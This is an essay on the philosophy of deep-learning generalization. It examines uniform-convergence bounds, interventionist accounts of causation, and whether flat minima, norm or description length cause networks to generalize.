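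*A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (Buchholz and Raidl, 2025) describes training as a process of falsification that rejects prediction rules that fit the data badly. On this account, training tests individual rules against the data, but it leaves open whether and why the surviving rules will do well on new data.

### Nagarajan and Kolter's construction

Zhang and colleagues showed that the whole class of functions a network can compute is too rich for a useful bound. Theorists responded by looking for a smaller class, the functions SGD actually reaches on real data, often by measuring how large the weights become. They still relied on uniform convergence, which requires training and test error to be close for every function in the class at once, on all but a fraction $\delta$ of training sets.

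Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, set out what a bound would need to explain generalization. It should be small, shrink like the real error as the network grows, apply to the unmodified network that SGD produces, and grow with the proportion of random labels. They knew of no bound that met all four conditions. They also added a fifth, that the bound should fall at the same rate as the error when the training set grows.

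To test the last condition, they trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on MNIST with a batch size of 1. They stopped when the score for the correct class exceeded every other score by at least 10 on 99% of the training digits. Test error fell roughly as m^−0.43, where m is the training set size. The bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68, because the weights moved further from their starting values as the data increased. Doubling the data therefore cut the test error by about a quarter and raised the bounds by at least about 60%.

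These bounds are still valid theorems after the experiment. The experiment refuted the idea that their complexity terms track whatever makes networks generalize better with more data. The result depends on the training settings, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches. In a post for Locus Lab, Kolter's research group, Nagarajan and Kolter responded to the suggestion that a few hard digits made the bounds grow. They found the same pattern in an artificial task where every example is equally typical.

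Their main result is a proof that uniform convergence can fail even for a linear classifier. Each input has two parts. The signal part, $x_1$, equals $2yu$, where $y$ is the label, 1 or −1, and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt{n}$. The noise part, $x_2$, consists of $D$ random numbers from a bell curve with mean zero and variance $32/D$. The noise has no relation to the label, and $D$ is much larger than $n$. The classifier computes

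$$h(x) = w_1 \cdot x_1 + w_2 \cdot x_2$$

and predicts the label from the sign. All weights start at zero. One gradient step of size 1 adds each training input, multiplied by its label, to the weights, which gives

$$w_1 = 2nu, \qquad w_2 = \text{the sum of } y\,x_2 \text{ over the training examples}$$

On a new input, the signal contributes $2nu \cdot 2yu = 4y$ to the score. The noise is independent of the training noise stored in $w_2$, so its contribution is typically about $32\sqrt{n/D}$, or 0.32 if $D$ is 10,000 times $n$. This changes the sign extremely rarely, so the test error is close to zero. On a training input, $w_2$ contains the same noise, which contributes about $32y$. The score is then about $36y$, so the training error is also zero.

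Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input, while keeping the signals and labels the same, changes each score to about $4y - 32y = -28y$, so the classifier gets every example wrong. Because the noise's bell curve is symmetric around zero, this reversed training set is exactly as probable as the original. The classifier fails on it because it memorized the original noise.

Uniform convergence allows us to ignore a fraction $\delta$ of training sets, but we must ignore the same ones for every classifier. To get a small bound, we would have to ignore at least one set from nearly every mirror-image pair, or about half of all training sets. Since $\delta$ is at most one quarter, many pairs remain intact. In each of these pairs, the classifier learned from one set has a test error near zero but misclassifies every example in the other set. The best possible uniform convergence bound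 is therefore close to 1, although the classifier generalizes almost perfectly.

Restricting the class doesn't help, because the argument considers only classifiers that the algorithm learns, all with tiny test errors. The simple bound with a prior also fails when the computer stores the weights at finite precision. Its proof also bounds how far training error exceeds test error, so replacing $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(2/\delta)$ gives a two-sided bound with almost the same value. Nagarajan and Kolter show that such bounds fail here even when they vary from one classifier to another.

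Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network, by experiment rather than proof. The two classes were points on concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. A two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units learned to tell them apart, and its test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all of them, because its decision boundary bulged around each training point far enough to cross both spheres. They conjecture that SGD generally finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale and complicated on a tiny one. The bulges occupy regions where new points almost never fall, so they make the bound vacuous without affecting the test error.

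### Replies to the construction

One reply is that only one direction of error matters. The reversed set shows only that a classifier can do worse on some training set than on new data, which is not a problem. In their Locus Lab post, Nagarajan and Kolter agree that a one-sided bound would work in their examples, but add that existing tools all produce two-sided ones. This includes PAC-Bayes bounds, which extend the simple bound to randomized classifiers, even though theorists usually state PAC-Bayes bounds in one direction only.

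In *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) proposed a weaker requirement that covers only functions with zero training error. When the reversed set is the training set, the troublesome classifier gets every example wrong, so the requirement does not cover it. They used this requirement to account for the success of minimum-norm solutions in a linear problem with many noise dimensions, where ordinary uniform convergence fails.

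*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2020) instead bounds the error of a surrogate, a second classifier related to the learned one, and accounts separately for the difference between the two. In the linear example, a natural surrogate keeps $w_1$ and discards $w_2$. An ordinary bound covers this surrogate because it has few parameters, and the noise in $w_2$ hardly affects predictions on new inputs. Lyle knew of two papers that avoid the problem with an auxiliary class of functions, but she doubted that uniform convergence would ever explain generalization, because a general guarantee has to ignore many particulars of the data.

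These replies show that uniform convergence can still work as a method of proof, at least in the examples they treat. But explaining why the linear classifier generalizes still requires knowing that $w_1$ points along the signal and that the noise in new inputs is unrelated to $w_2$. Someone who knew these two facts could work out the test error without any bound.

### Whether a tight bound explains

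Hempel and Paul Oppenheim developed the deductive-nomological account in 1948, which holds that to explain something is to derive it from laws. A tight bound comes fairly close to meeting this account. The premises are the theorem, the independence of the examples, the network's perfect fit and its 8,000-bit description. The conclusion, allowing for a 5% chance that the bound fails, is that the network's test error is at most 24%.

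The flagpole is one case of a valid deduction that doesn't explain its conclusion, and Wesley Salmon gave another. In his argument, nobody who regularly takes birth-control pills becomes pregnant, and John Jones regularly takes his wife's birth-control pills, so he doesn't become pregnant. Even if the pills never fail, they have nothing to do with it, because he wouldn't have become pregnant without them.

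Tightening the bound doesn't remove this difficulty. Suppose we test a finished network on 10,000 held-out images. We are considering only one function, so $P(h) = 1$ and the complexity term is 0.012. If the network gets 15% of those images wrong, its test error is at most 16.2%, with 95% confidence. This bound is much tighter than 24%, but it doesn't explain why the network does well.

Lotfi and colleagues (2022) claim in their paper's title that their *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds* are *So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. They train networks within a low-dimensional subspace of weight space, round the resulting parameters, and count the bits needed to describe them. They recommend priors that use no data when the goal is explanation, because a prior learned from part of the data can give a tight bound while hiding most of the learning. Wilson, a co-author, goes further and thinks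 that bounds of this kind already explain generalization.

The claim has some merit. A network that fits random labels almost certainly has no short description, so description length distinguishes the two runs in the randomization experiments. The guarantee also holds regardless of how the network was trained, and an explanation that doesn't depend on the details of training would be more general.

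The bound covers the compressed network, but the original question may be about the uncompressed one. Nagarajan and Kolter raise this problem with their linear classifier, which has a useful bound when $w_2$ is set to zero. In their view, that bound doesn't fully explain why the classifier with $w_2$ succeeds.

The linear example supports a stronger objection. For most training sets, no code chosen in advance can give the learned weights a short description, because a short description would produce a tight bound, which the construction rules out. Deleting $w_2$ makes the description short, yet test error is close to zero both before and after. Here a short description is roughly as irrelevant to low test error as the pills are to John Jones not getting pregnant. Description length may matter for networks trained on photographs, but the bound cannot settle whether it does, because a longer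 description raises the upper limit whether the test error itself rises, falls or stays the same.

Regularities in the photographs could make a short description possible and also make new images predictable from old ones. We could then deduce low test error from the short description, as we deduce a flagpole's height from its shadow, without having found what causes the low error. Even if brevity does contribute, a bound of 24% could only help explain why the error is not above 24%. If the actual error is 15%, the bound doesn't explain why it isn't 20%. To find out whether brevity matters, someone would have to lengthen a network's description while keeping its training data and training error the same, and then measure its test error.

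## What it takes for something to be a cause of generalization

An experimenter can lengthen a network's description only by editing its weights, and the edit may also change something else that affects test error. Whether brevity, flatness or a small norm causes generalization therefore depends on what counts as changing only one thing, a question that interventionists have answered.

### Woodward's definition

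On James Woodward's account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, in the circumstances under discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses a barometer to show why not every change to X counts as an intervention. Falling air pressure lowers the reading and brings storms, so low readings predict storms. Suppose someone sets the dial by hand, but always to match the air pressure. Low readings will still predict storms, though the dial has no effect on the weather.

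Woodward's conditions rule out such cases. Someone who changes X to find out whether it affects Y has intervened on X only if:

- the intervention alone sets X, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes;
- the intervention affects Y only through X, if at all (a pill that works because patients expect it to work fails this condition as a test of the drug);
- nothing that brings about the intervention affects Y by another route, as the air pressure does when it guides the hand on the dial;
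- every other cause of Y keeps its value, except those that X itself changes on the way to Y.

The randomization experiments come close to meeting all of these conditions. A random number generator chose the new labels, so they no longer depended on the images. It could affect accuracy on new images only through the training labels. Zhang and colleagues did not give random labels only to networks they expected to do badly, and they kept the images, architecture and training settings the same. The relation between images and labels is therefore a cause of generalization in Woodward's sense.

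The size of an effect depends on the background. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes $do(X = x)$ for setting X to the value $x$, as opposed to observing that X has that value. If $B$ stands for the background circumstances and $E$ for the average over repeated trials, the effect of changing X from $x'$ to $x$ is

$$E[\,Y \mid do(X = x),\, B\,] \;-\; E[\,Y \mid do(X = x'),\, B\,]$$

In the randomization paper, using true labels instead of random ones raised test accuracy by 76 points for the small Inception and by 40 points for the one-layer perceptron. So the labels have no single effect size, and neither does any other cause whose effect depends on the architecture.

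The definition doesn't require anyone to carry out the intervention. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but any real process that moved the moon, such as a massive body passing by, would probably also disturb the tides directly. Woodward thinks the causal claim is still legitimate, because we can use Newtonian theory to work out what the tides would do if only the moon's pull changed.

Finding no effect is harder to interpret than finding one. Widening a network might lower test error by one route and raise it equally by another, for a total effect of zero. Detecting either route would require a separate intervention to hold the other fixed. Geneticists face a related problem when one group of genes produces a trait and a second group takes over if the first stops working. Disabling the first group alone changes nothing, so they disable the backup and then vary the first. Similarly, switching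 off dropout and seeing no change does not show that dropout has no effect, because weight decay may compensate for its absence.

### Invariance

A relationship is invariant, in Woodward's terminology, if it continues to hold when people intervene on the things it relates. Doubling the weight on a spring doubles how far it stretches, unless the weight is heavy enough to deform the spring. Woodward (2000) allows a relationship to be invariant within one range of changes and fail outside it, and he treats some relationships as more invariant than others.

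He also holds that some laws explain nothing, because they do not relate changes in one thing to changes in another. For example, Salmon's rule about birth-control pills gives no way of changing whether John Jones becomes pregnant. An upper limit on test error has a similar defect.

Nagarajan and Kolter's measurements on MNIST relate changes in training set size to changes in test error. Anyone with more digits could use the rate at which test error fell to predict the effect of adding them. The relationship would fail if the labels were random, because more data would not help the network do better than guessing. The rate might also differ for another architecture. These restrictions don't make the relationship false, but they limit what it can explain.

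The same idea gives a way to compare proposed explanations. The claim "SGD finds solutions that generalize when similar images tend to share a label" is more invariant than "SGD finds solutions that generalize", because it still holds when the labels are randomized. The next step is to check whether an explanation holds across architectures, batch sizes and kinds of data. An explanation that holds only for one network on CIFAR-10 may be correct about that network, but it would be a poor explanation of why deep networks in general do well.

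### From training choices to test error

The main causal order is simple:

$$\text{architecture, data, starting weights, algorithm} \;\rightarrow\; \text{final weights} \;\rightarrow\; \text{function} \;\rightarrow\; \text{test error}$$

A researcher can set everything to the left of the first arrow. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* stresses that these ingredients are explicit and that one can record every weight and gradient during training, which makes experiments unusually easy to replicate. To test whether the learning rate matters, a researcher trains a network, changes only that number in the code, and trains again. Using the same random seed gives both runs the same starting weights and order of examples, so Woodward's conditions are easy to meet. But changing the architecture usually changes the number of weights, so the two runs cannot start from the same ones,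 and the researcher has to compare averages over many random starts.

A researcher intervenes on a training run, not a finished network. Someone planning a run can choose either Inception or a perceptron, and can ask what difference the choice would make. Some interventionists deny that being a raven can cause anything, because nobody has a coherent idea of what it would be to change a raven into a kitten. A similar worry might seem to apply to architecture if the intervention had to turn a finished Inception into a perceptron.

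The distribution of images affects test error through both the images the network trains on and the new images it has to classify. Replacing photographs with drawings in both sets therefore changes two causes at once. To measure the effect of the training data, one has to change the training set and keep the test images the same.

A researcher cannot set flatness, norm or simplicity in this way, and can change them only by changing the weights or something earlier that leads to different weights. The final weights determine the norm. Flatness depends on the weights and also on the training data, because the loss does. Simplicity depends on the function the weights compute and on the language used to write the shortest program for it.

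Weight decay is one way to lower the norm. It resembles what philosophers call a soft intervention, which adds an outside influence on a variable without cutting the variable off from its usual causes. Giving people random amounts of extra money is a soft intervention on their income, since they keep their salaries. Under weight decay, the data and the learning rate still affect the norm. But weight decay acts on every step of training, so it may also change the flatness of the solution and the function the network computes. If these changes affect test error other than through the norm, weight decay is a fat-handed intervention, meaning that it alters other causes of the outcome along with the intended one. An improvement in test error would then not show that the smaller norm was responsible.

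### Total cholesterol and complexity

Even when an intervention is done carefully, it can be unclear what it changes. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines imagine researchers who find that high cholesterol is correlated with heart disease and recommend diets that lower cholesterol. The researchers do not know that there are two kinds of cholesterol: LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Total cholesterol is low if both are low, medium if only one is high, and high if both are high. The invented risks of heart disease are as follows.

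| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

Setting total cholesterol to medium gives a risk of 10% if HDL is high and 80% if LDL is high. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. A randomized trial wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would measure the effect of whichever diet or drug the doctors used. Observing people wouldn't help much either. In the imagined population, 20% have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, so people with medium total cholesterol have an average risk of 61%. Neither way of setting the total to medium produces that figure.

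A network's norm can behave the same way. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier, $w_1$ stores the signal and $w_2$ stores the noise of the $n$ training examples. The squared length of $w_1$ is $4n$ and that of $w_2$ is about $32n$, so the norm of the whole weight vector is about $6\sqrt{n}$. The table shows how some simple edits affect the trained classifier when the noise has 10,000 times as many dimensions as there are examples.

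| Edit to the weights | Norm | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6\sqrt{n}$ | 0% | About 0% |
| Delete $w_2$ | $2\sqrt{n}$ | 0% | About 0% |
| Delete $w_1$ and shrink $w_2$ | $2\sqrt{n}$ | 0% | About 50% |
| Reverse the sign of $w_1$ | $6\sqrt{n}$ | 0% | About 100% |

With $w_1$ deleted, the stored noise still identifies every training example, but it is unrelated to the labels of new examples, so the classifier does no better than chance on them. With $w_1$ reversed, each training example scores about $-4y + 32y = 28y$, which has the correct sign, but a new example scores about $-4y$, which has the wrong sign. We can't say what would happen to test error if the norm were $2\sqrt{n}$ until we specify how to reach that norm.

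Reversing $w_1$ ruins the classifier but hardly changes its description length, which also counts against description length as the cause. Neither the norm nor the description length measures which way $w_1$ points. With photographs, training may reach short descriptions only in ways that also improve predictions, but showing that would take an experiment.

"Complexity" is even more ambiguous, because the word refers to several quantities. If it means the number of weights, the small Inception and the three-layer perceptron in the randomization paper have nearly the same complexity, though the Inception did far better on new images. If it means the norm, Zhang and colleagues raised it by preprocessing the MNIST digits, and test error halved. Complexity may still be harmful, but "complexity causes overfitting" isn't a definite causal claim until it specifies which quantity is changed and how.

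Spirtes and Scheines consider several honest answers to an ambiguous question about a property's effect. One can give the whole range of possible effects, weight the ways of changing the property by how probable they are, or reply "can't tell". Weighting makes sense for an engineer who will only ever lower the norm by weight decay and can measure what weight decay does. Reporting the result of one method as the effect of the property is misleading.

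Some changes to a composite quantity have the same effect however they are made. In a second version of the example, the risk is 10% when total cholesterol is low, 30% when it is medium and 80% when it is high, whatever the mix of HDL and LDL. Setting the total then has a definite effect on risk, even though doctors can still change it only by changing HDL or LDL. This suggests a test for flatness, norm and simplicity, which is to bring networks to the same value of the property in several ways and check whether their test errors agree. The more of these ways lead to the same test error, the stronger the case for calling the property itself a cause.

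### Whether a property of the weights can be a cause

According to one philosophical argument, such tests are pointless because a network's norm can never be a cause of its test error. Woodward's conditions require an intervention to leave the other causes of the outcome unchanged. The final weights are one of those causes, so an intervention on the norm would have to change the norm without changing the weights, which is impossible because the weights determine the norm. The same argument would rule out flatness and simplicity.

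Philosophers call this the causal exclusion argument and usually discuss it for minds and brains. They say mental states supervene on brain states, meaning there can be no mental difference without a physical one. If the physical state already fully causes an effect, the mental state seems to have nothing left to contribute. Baumgartner and others have debated whether Woodward's theory avoids this conclusion or implies it.

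Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that the argument holds the wrong things fixed. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, adds that an intervention on a higher-level variable also changes the lower-level state that realizes it to match the new value. That lower-level state is therefore not a confounder. For example, an experimenter can show that heating a gas raises its pressure without keeping every molecule moving as before. Stern and Eva, in *Anti-reductionist Interventionism*, defend higher-level causes against a more technical version of the argument, which they think relies on unmotivated assumptions.

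Woodward's reply seems right, as the demand would rule out temperature, pressure and most other causes that scientists cite. But it shows only that supervening properties can be causes. Total cholesterol supervenes on HDL and LDL, and in the first version of the example it has no definite effect on heart disease. A gas's temperature does have a definite effect on its pressure because, in ordinary conditions, almost any arrangement of molecules with the same temperature and density produces the same pressure. The claim that flat minima cause good generalization requires flatness to resemble temperature in this respect.

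Even given this reply, an experimenter still has to control for other properties of the weights. A network's weights determine its norm, so an experimenter can't change the norm while holding them fixed. But the flatness of the minimum and the simplicity of the function can vary at a given norm, so either could confound an experiment on the norm.

*Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* treats manipulations that affect a whole and its parts together as fat-handed, and denies that one level causes the other. This approach suits the relation between a network's weights and their norm. Editing the weights changes the norm by definition, so there is no intervening process to discover. The causal question is whether either one affects the network's performance on new images.

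Someone might accept that higher-level causes exist and still prefer an explanation in terms of weights. Interventionists value explanations that show what would have happened if things had been different. A full list of a network's weights, together with its architecture, determines its output on every image, while the norm of the weights does not. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, doubts that interventionism can show why higher-level explanations are ever better. Invariance offers a partial answer, because a true claim about a property that networks share could apply to thousands of them, while a list of weights describes only one.

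### Whether causal explanation is out of place

Grimsley, in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that causal explanations of deep networks are probably impossible. A network has so many connected units that the value of one "cannot be disentangled" from the values of the others, so nobody can change one surgically. Without surgical interventions, Grimsley concludes, we cannot find out what depends on what. The main example is attention, a component that assigns weights to the parts of an input. Other researchers had scrambled those weights, or removed the largest ones, and found that the network's output stayed the same. They concluded that the weights do not explain the output.

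Woodward's conditions do not require a complete map of the dependencies among a network's millions of units, which nobody can take in. A program can set one unit to zero, keep the input the same and recompute the layers above. The later units will change, but the conditions allow this because those units lie on the route from the first unit to the output. Grimsley calls a system non-interpretable when no complete account of the relations between its steps exists, then infers that no pattern of dependence can be established for it. This does not follow, because an incomplete account can still contain many true claims about what depends on what.

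Grimsley also focuses mostly on single decisions, such as why a network gave a film review a low score. Generalization is a property of the whole function, and much of the evidence about it comes from changing how networks are trained. Researchers can repeat a training run with one factor changed even if they don't understand any unit in the resulting network. The worry about entanglement applies more strongly to claims about flatness or norm, because experimenters often change several properties at once.

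Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, objects to causal language for a different reason. A trained model is an abstract object, a function that many computers can run, and abstract objects don't have causes. Buijsman concludes that we should understand explanations of models in the same way as explanations in mathematics, but keeps most of Woodward's framework. The function still depends on the training data, the optimizer, the architecture and the starting weights, and changes to these satisfy Woodward's conditions once the word "cause" is removed from them.

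Being able to calculate one thing from another doesn't show that the second explains the first. The height of a flagpole can be calculated from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Similarly, it may be possible to work out the training data from the trained weights and enough detail about the training, but the weights don't explain the data. Buijsman argues that any computer running the program must read the data before it computes the final weights, so a change to the data can affect the weights but not the reverse.

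Much of this argument, like Grimsley's, concerns why a model gives a particular output for a particular input. Buijsman does discuss accuracy in one case, where face-recognition systems were less accurate for people with darker skin. The training data contained mostly light-skinned faces, and more representative data greatly reduced the difference. The makeup of the training data looks like a good causal explanation, because people collected the photographs, a machine ran the training, and the system then failed to recognize some people.

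Buijsman's point holds for the middle of the causal order, where the architecture and final weights determine the function by calculation. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the same calculation gave another answer. But a researcher who changes the learning rate performs a different calculation, and asking what would happen then doesn't require supposing that mathematics were different. Test error also depends on what the new images are like, which depends on physical things such as cameras, cats and dogs. Calling the dependence causal or mathematical would not change the results of repeated training runs.

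*Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance* (Räz, 2022) offers another alternative, building on Wesley Salmon's idea that we explain something by sorting cases into groups by the factors that change its probability. Suppose 90% of mangoes of medium softness are good and 20% of all others are, whatever their colour. Sorting mangoes into these two groups captures everything colour and softness can reveal about quality. Salmon calls the groups homogeneous because dividing either one further by colour would not change the probabilities. Räz proves that such a partition is equivalent to a minimal sufficient statistic, the coarsest summary of the data that loses no relevant information.

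The link to networks is the information bottleneck, a method for finding a summary $T$ of an input $X$ that helps to predict a label $Y$. It looks for the summary that minimizes

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

where $I$ measures how much one variable reveals about another and $\beta$ sets how much prediction counts. A good summary forgets most of the image but keeps what bears on the label. According to the theory, deep networks implicitly solve this problem, so that they discard the irrelevant details they might otherwise have memorized. Räz calls the resulting explanation "general, mathematical, and subcausal".

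An account based only on probabilities has a known limit, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with two sets of equations. Let $X$ be the learning rate, $Y$ the norm and $Z$ the test error, with $U$, $V$ and $W$ for everything else. In both sets, $Y = aX + U$. They differ about test error:

$$Z = bX + cY + V \qquad \text{or} \qquad Z = dX + W$$

If $d = b + ac$ and $W = cU + V$, the two sets imply the same correlations among learning rate, norm and test error. But changing the norm by itself would change test error only under the first set. Intervening on the norm could therefore distinguish them, while data from ordinary training runs could not without further assumptions, no matter how many runs were included.

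Räz's account might still explain why a network that keeps only relevant information predicts well, but it is less clear that the account explains generalization. A minimal sufficient statistic depends on the true distribution of images and labels, while the network is trained only on a sample. The network could discard every detail that is irrelevant in its sample and still keep one that predicts the training labels only by chance. We would still have to explain why the summary it learned also works for new images.

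Buijsman discusses the same theory as a non-causal explanation of why networks don't overfit, but also states it as the claim that a network would have overfitted much more without a late phase of training in which it compresses what it has stored. This is a prediction about an intervention, so researchers can test it by training networks that do and do not compress. Andrew Saxe and colleagues did so in 2018 and reported that networks without a compression phase could still generalize.

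## Testing whether flat minima cause generalization

Saxe and colleagues compared networks that compress with networks that don't, but the two groups may also have differed in other ways. Research on flatness has the same problem. Early studies reported correlations, later ones added statistical controls, and recent ones alter training so that networks end at flatter or sharper minima.

### Correlations between sharpness and test error

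In 1997 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published an algorithm that searched for flat minima and generalized well on two-class problems. They reasoned that weights at a flat minimum need less precision and so can be described in fewer bits. Interest revived in 2016, when Keskar and colleagues reported that networks trained with large batches ended at sharper minima and did worse on new data than networks trained with small batches.

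Keskar's team set the batch size themselves, so their result is good evidence that batch size affects test error. It is much weaker evidence that sharpness does, because batch size might change sharpness and test error by separate routes, just as falling air pressure both lowers a barometer's reading and brings a storm.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tried to reduce this problem by varying many settings at once. They chose three options each for batch size, learning rate, dropout, weight decay, optimizer, depth and width, and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with each of the $3^7 = 2{,}187$ combinations. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. They stopped each run at about the same low training loss, then calculated 40 complexity measures, which are quantities that theory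 or earlier experiments had linked to the generalization gap.

To score a measure, they compared networks in pairs:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs the measure ranks correctly} - \text{pairs it ranks wrongly}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A score of 1 means the network with the higher value always has the larger gap, and −1 means it always has the smaller gap. This score can mislead, because a measure that detected only a network's depth, and guessed between networks of equal depth, would score 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also calculated $\tau$ within small groups of networks that differed in only one setting, then averaged the results. The depth-only measure gets 0.11 on this controlled score.

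Jiang and colleagues also used a test meant to come closer to causation. It compares networks that share the values of up to two settings, and measures how much information their ranking by sharpness, for example, gives about their ranking by generalization gap. The result is a number between 0 and 1, and they kept the lowest value across all choices of shared settings.

| Measure | Overall score | Controlled score | Conditional test |
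|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, adjusted for the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.0544 |
| Sharpness, original version | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.0224 |
| Path norm (combines the weights along each route from input to output) | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.0240 |
| Norm of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.0038 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 | 0.00 |
| Spectral bound (based on how much each layer can stretch its input) | −0.537 | −0.434 | 0.0359 |
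| The true gap, blurred by random noise of about 5 points | 0.438 | 0.256 | 0.0503 |

The adjusted sharpness measure is how far the weights can move in the worst direction, relative to their size, before training error exceeds 10%. It ranked the networks by generalization gap slightly more accurately than a baseline that used the true gap with noise added. The spectral bound's ranking was negatively correlated with the true one.

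These results make flatness a serious candidate, but the design cannot establish it as a cause. The researchers intervened on batch size, depth and the other settings, and sharpness changed as a result. Fixing two settings leaves five that can affect sharpness and the generalization gap separately. Fixing all seven would leave one network in each group and nothing to compare. The test is also valid only if a setting influences generalization solely by changing some measurable property of the network. If a higher learning rate made minima flatter and functions simpler, and only the simplicity mattered, sharpness could still pass the test. Jiang and colleagues call their controlled score only a "small step" towards finding causes.

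Averages can also hide failures. When only dropout varied, the original sharpness measure scored −0.359, so sharper networks tended to have smaller generalization gaps. Dziugaite and colleagues looked for such failures systematically in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), using 24 measures derived from the earlier study and 1.6 million ranking comparisons. Every measure had at least one experimental setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change. Some measures were fairly reliable on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but none was reliable on both SVHN and CIFAR-10.

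Sharpness may still affect generalization even if it ranks networks wrongly in one setting, because a stronger cause may have had the opposite effect. But the wrong ranking is evidence against the broader claim that flatness explains why some networks generalize better than others. In Woodward's terms, the relationship between sharpness and the generalization gap is not invariant enough to support that claim.

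Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, found that these measures can change greatly even when generalization hardly does. They trained a 50-layer network on between 100 and 50,000 clothing images from Fashion-MNIST. Under SGD with momentum, the path norm, one such measure, started at about 100,000 and fell as they added data. With Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, it was near 0.1 and moved up and down. Cutting Adam's learning rate to a tenth raised it above 100,000. The three sets of networks had similar test errors.

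They also examined a measure from the sharpness family, which depends on how much random disturbance the weights tolerate. It was much steadier under changes to the optimizer. But it took almost the same values on handwritten digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10 photographs, although the network makes far more errors on the photographs. It therefore could not help explain why a network does better on one dataset than on another.

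### Making a minimum sharper without changing the function

In 2017 Dinh and colleagues raised a more basic objection, which a network with two weights is enough to illustrate. It multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, and its only training example has input 1 and target 1. The loss is

$$L(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$$

Every pair with $ab=1$ fits the example perfectly and computes the same function, which returns its input unchanged. The usual measures of sharpness come from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The second derivative is $b^2$ with respect to $a$ and $a^2$ with respect to $b$, and the trace is their sum, $a^2+b^2$. The trace is 2 at $a=b=1$ and 100.01 at $a=10$, $b=0.1$.

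Adding 0.1 to $b$ raises the loss to 0.005 at the first minimum and to 0.5 at the second, so the second is sharper. But before this change both networks give the same output for every input, so they have the same test error. Similar rescaling works in networks whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Multiplying the weights into such a unit by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten changes the sharpness without changing the function.

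Rescaling is an unusually clean intervention because it changes the Hessian trace without changing the network's function, so test error stays exactly the same. Anyone who says that a smaller trace causes better generalization must therefore mean reducing it in some other way. Total cholesterol was ambiguous in the same way, because the effect of changing it on heart disease depended on whether LDL or HDL changed.

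Defenders of flatness answered by measuring it differently. In the example, one can multiply each second derivative by the square of the weight it belongs to:

$$a^2 \cdot b^2 + b^2 \cdot a^2 = 2 \quad \text{whenever } ab=1$$

This amounts to changing weights by a percentage instead of a fixed amount. Raising $b$ by 10% increases the loss to 0.005 at both minima. Relative flatness, which Petzka and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies a similar correction to a single layer of a real network. In *Rényi Sharpness*, Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025) measure how unevenly the curvature is spread over different directions, which doesn't change when a layer is rescaled. They report strong and consistent correlations with generalization.

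Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, add that Dinh's argument fails under weight decay. In the example, the squared norm of the weights is also $a^2+b^2$, so weight decay would pull the sharp solution back towards $a=b=1$. Their measure, the soft rank, replaces each curvature $h$ with $h/(h+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay, and sums the results. With $\lambda=0.01$, the soft rank is 0.995 at the flat minimum and 0.9999 at the sharp one, so by this measure each has about one curved direction.

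These replies show that the objection defeats only crude measures of flatness. But because rescaling leaves the new measures unchanged, researchers can no longer use it to vary flatness while keeping the function fixed. They have to change the function, and the new function may generalize better or worse for other reasons.

Minima that are flatter by the new measures don't always generalize better either. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, applied several of these measures, including relative flatness, to networks trained with and without weight decay, data augmentation and a method that seeks flat minima. The regularized networks often ended at sharper minima and still did better on new images. Flatter networks had smaller generalization gaps among those trained without regularization, but not among those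 trained with augmentation and the flatness-seeking method. Flatness may make some difference among networks trained alike, but it can't explain why regularization helps if regularization often makes minima sharper.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

The flatness-seeking method is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues published in 2021. Ordinary training lowers the loss at the current weights $w$. SAM lowers the worst loss within a distance $\rho$ of them:

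$$\min_w \; \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} \; L(w+\epsilon)$$

Finding the true worst point would take too much computation, so SAM approximates it. At each step it calculates the gradient, moves the weights a distance $\rho$ uphill, calculates the gradient again there, and uses that second gradient to update the original weights. This takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary step.

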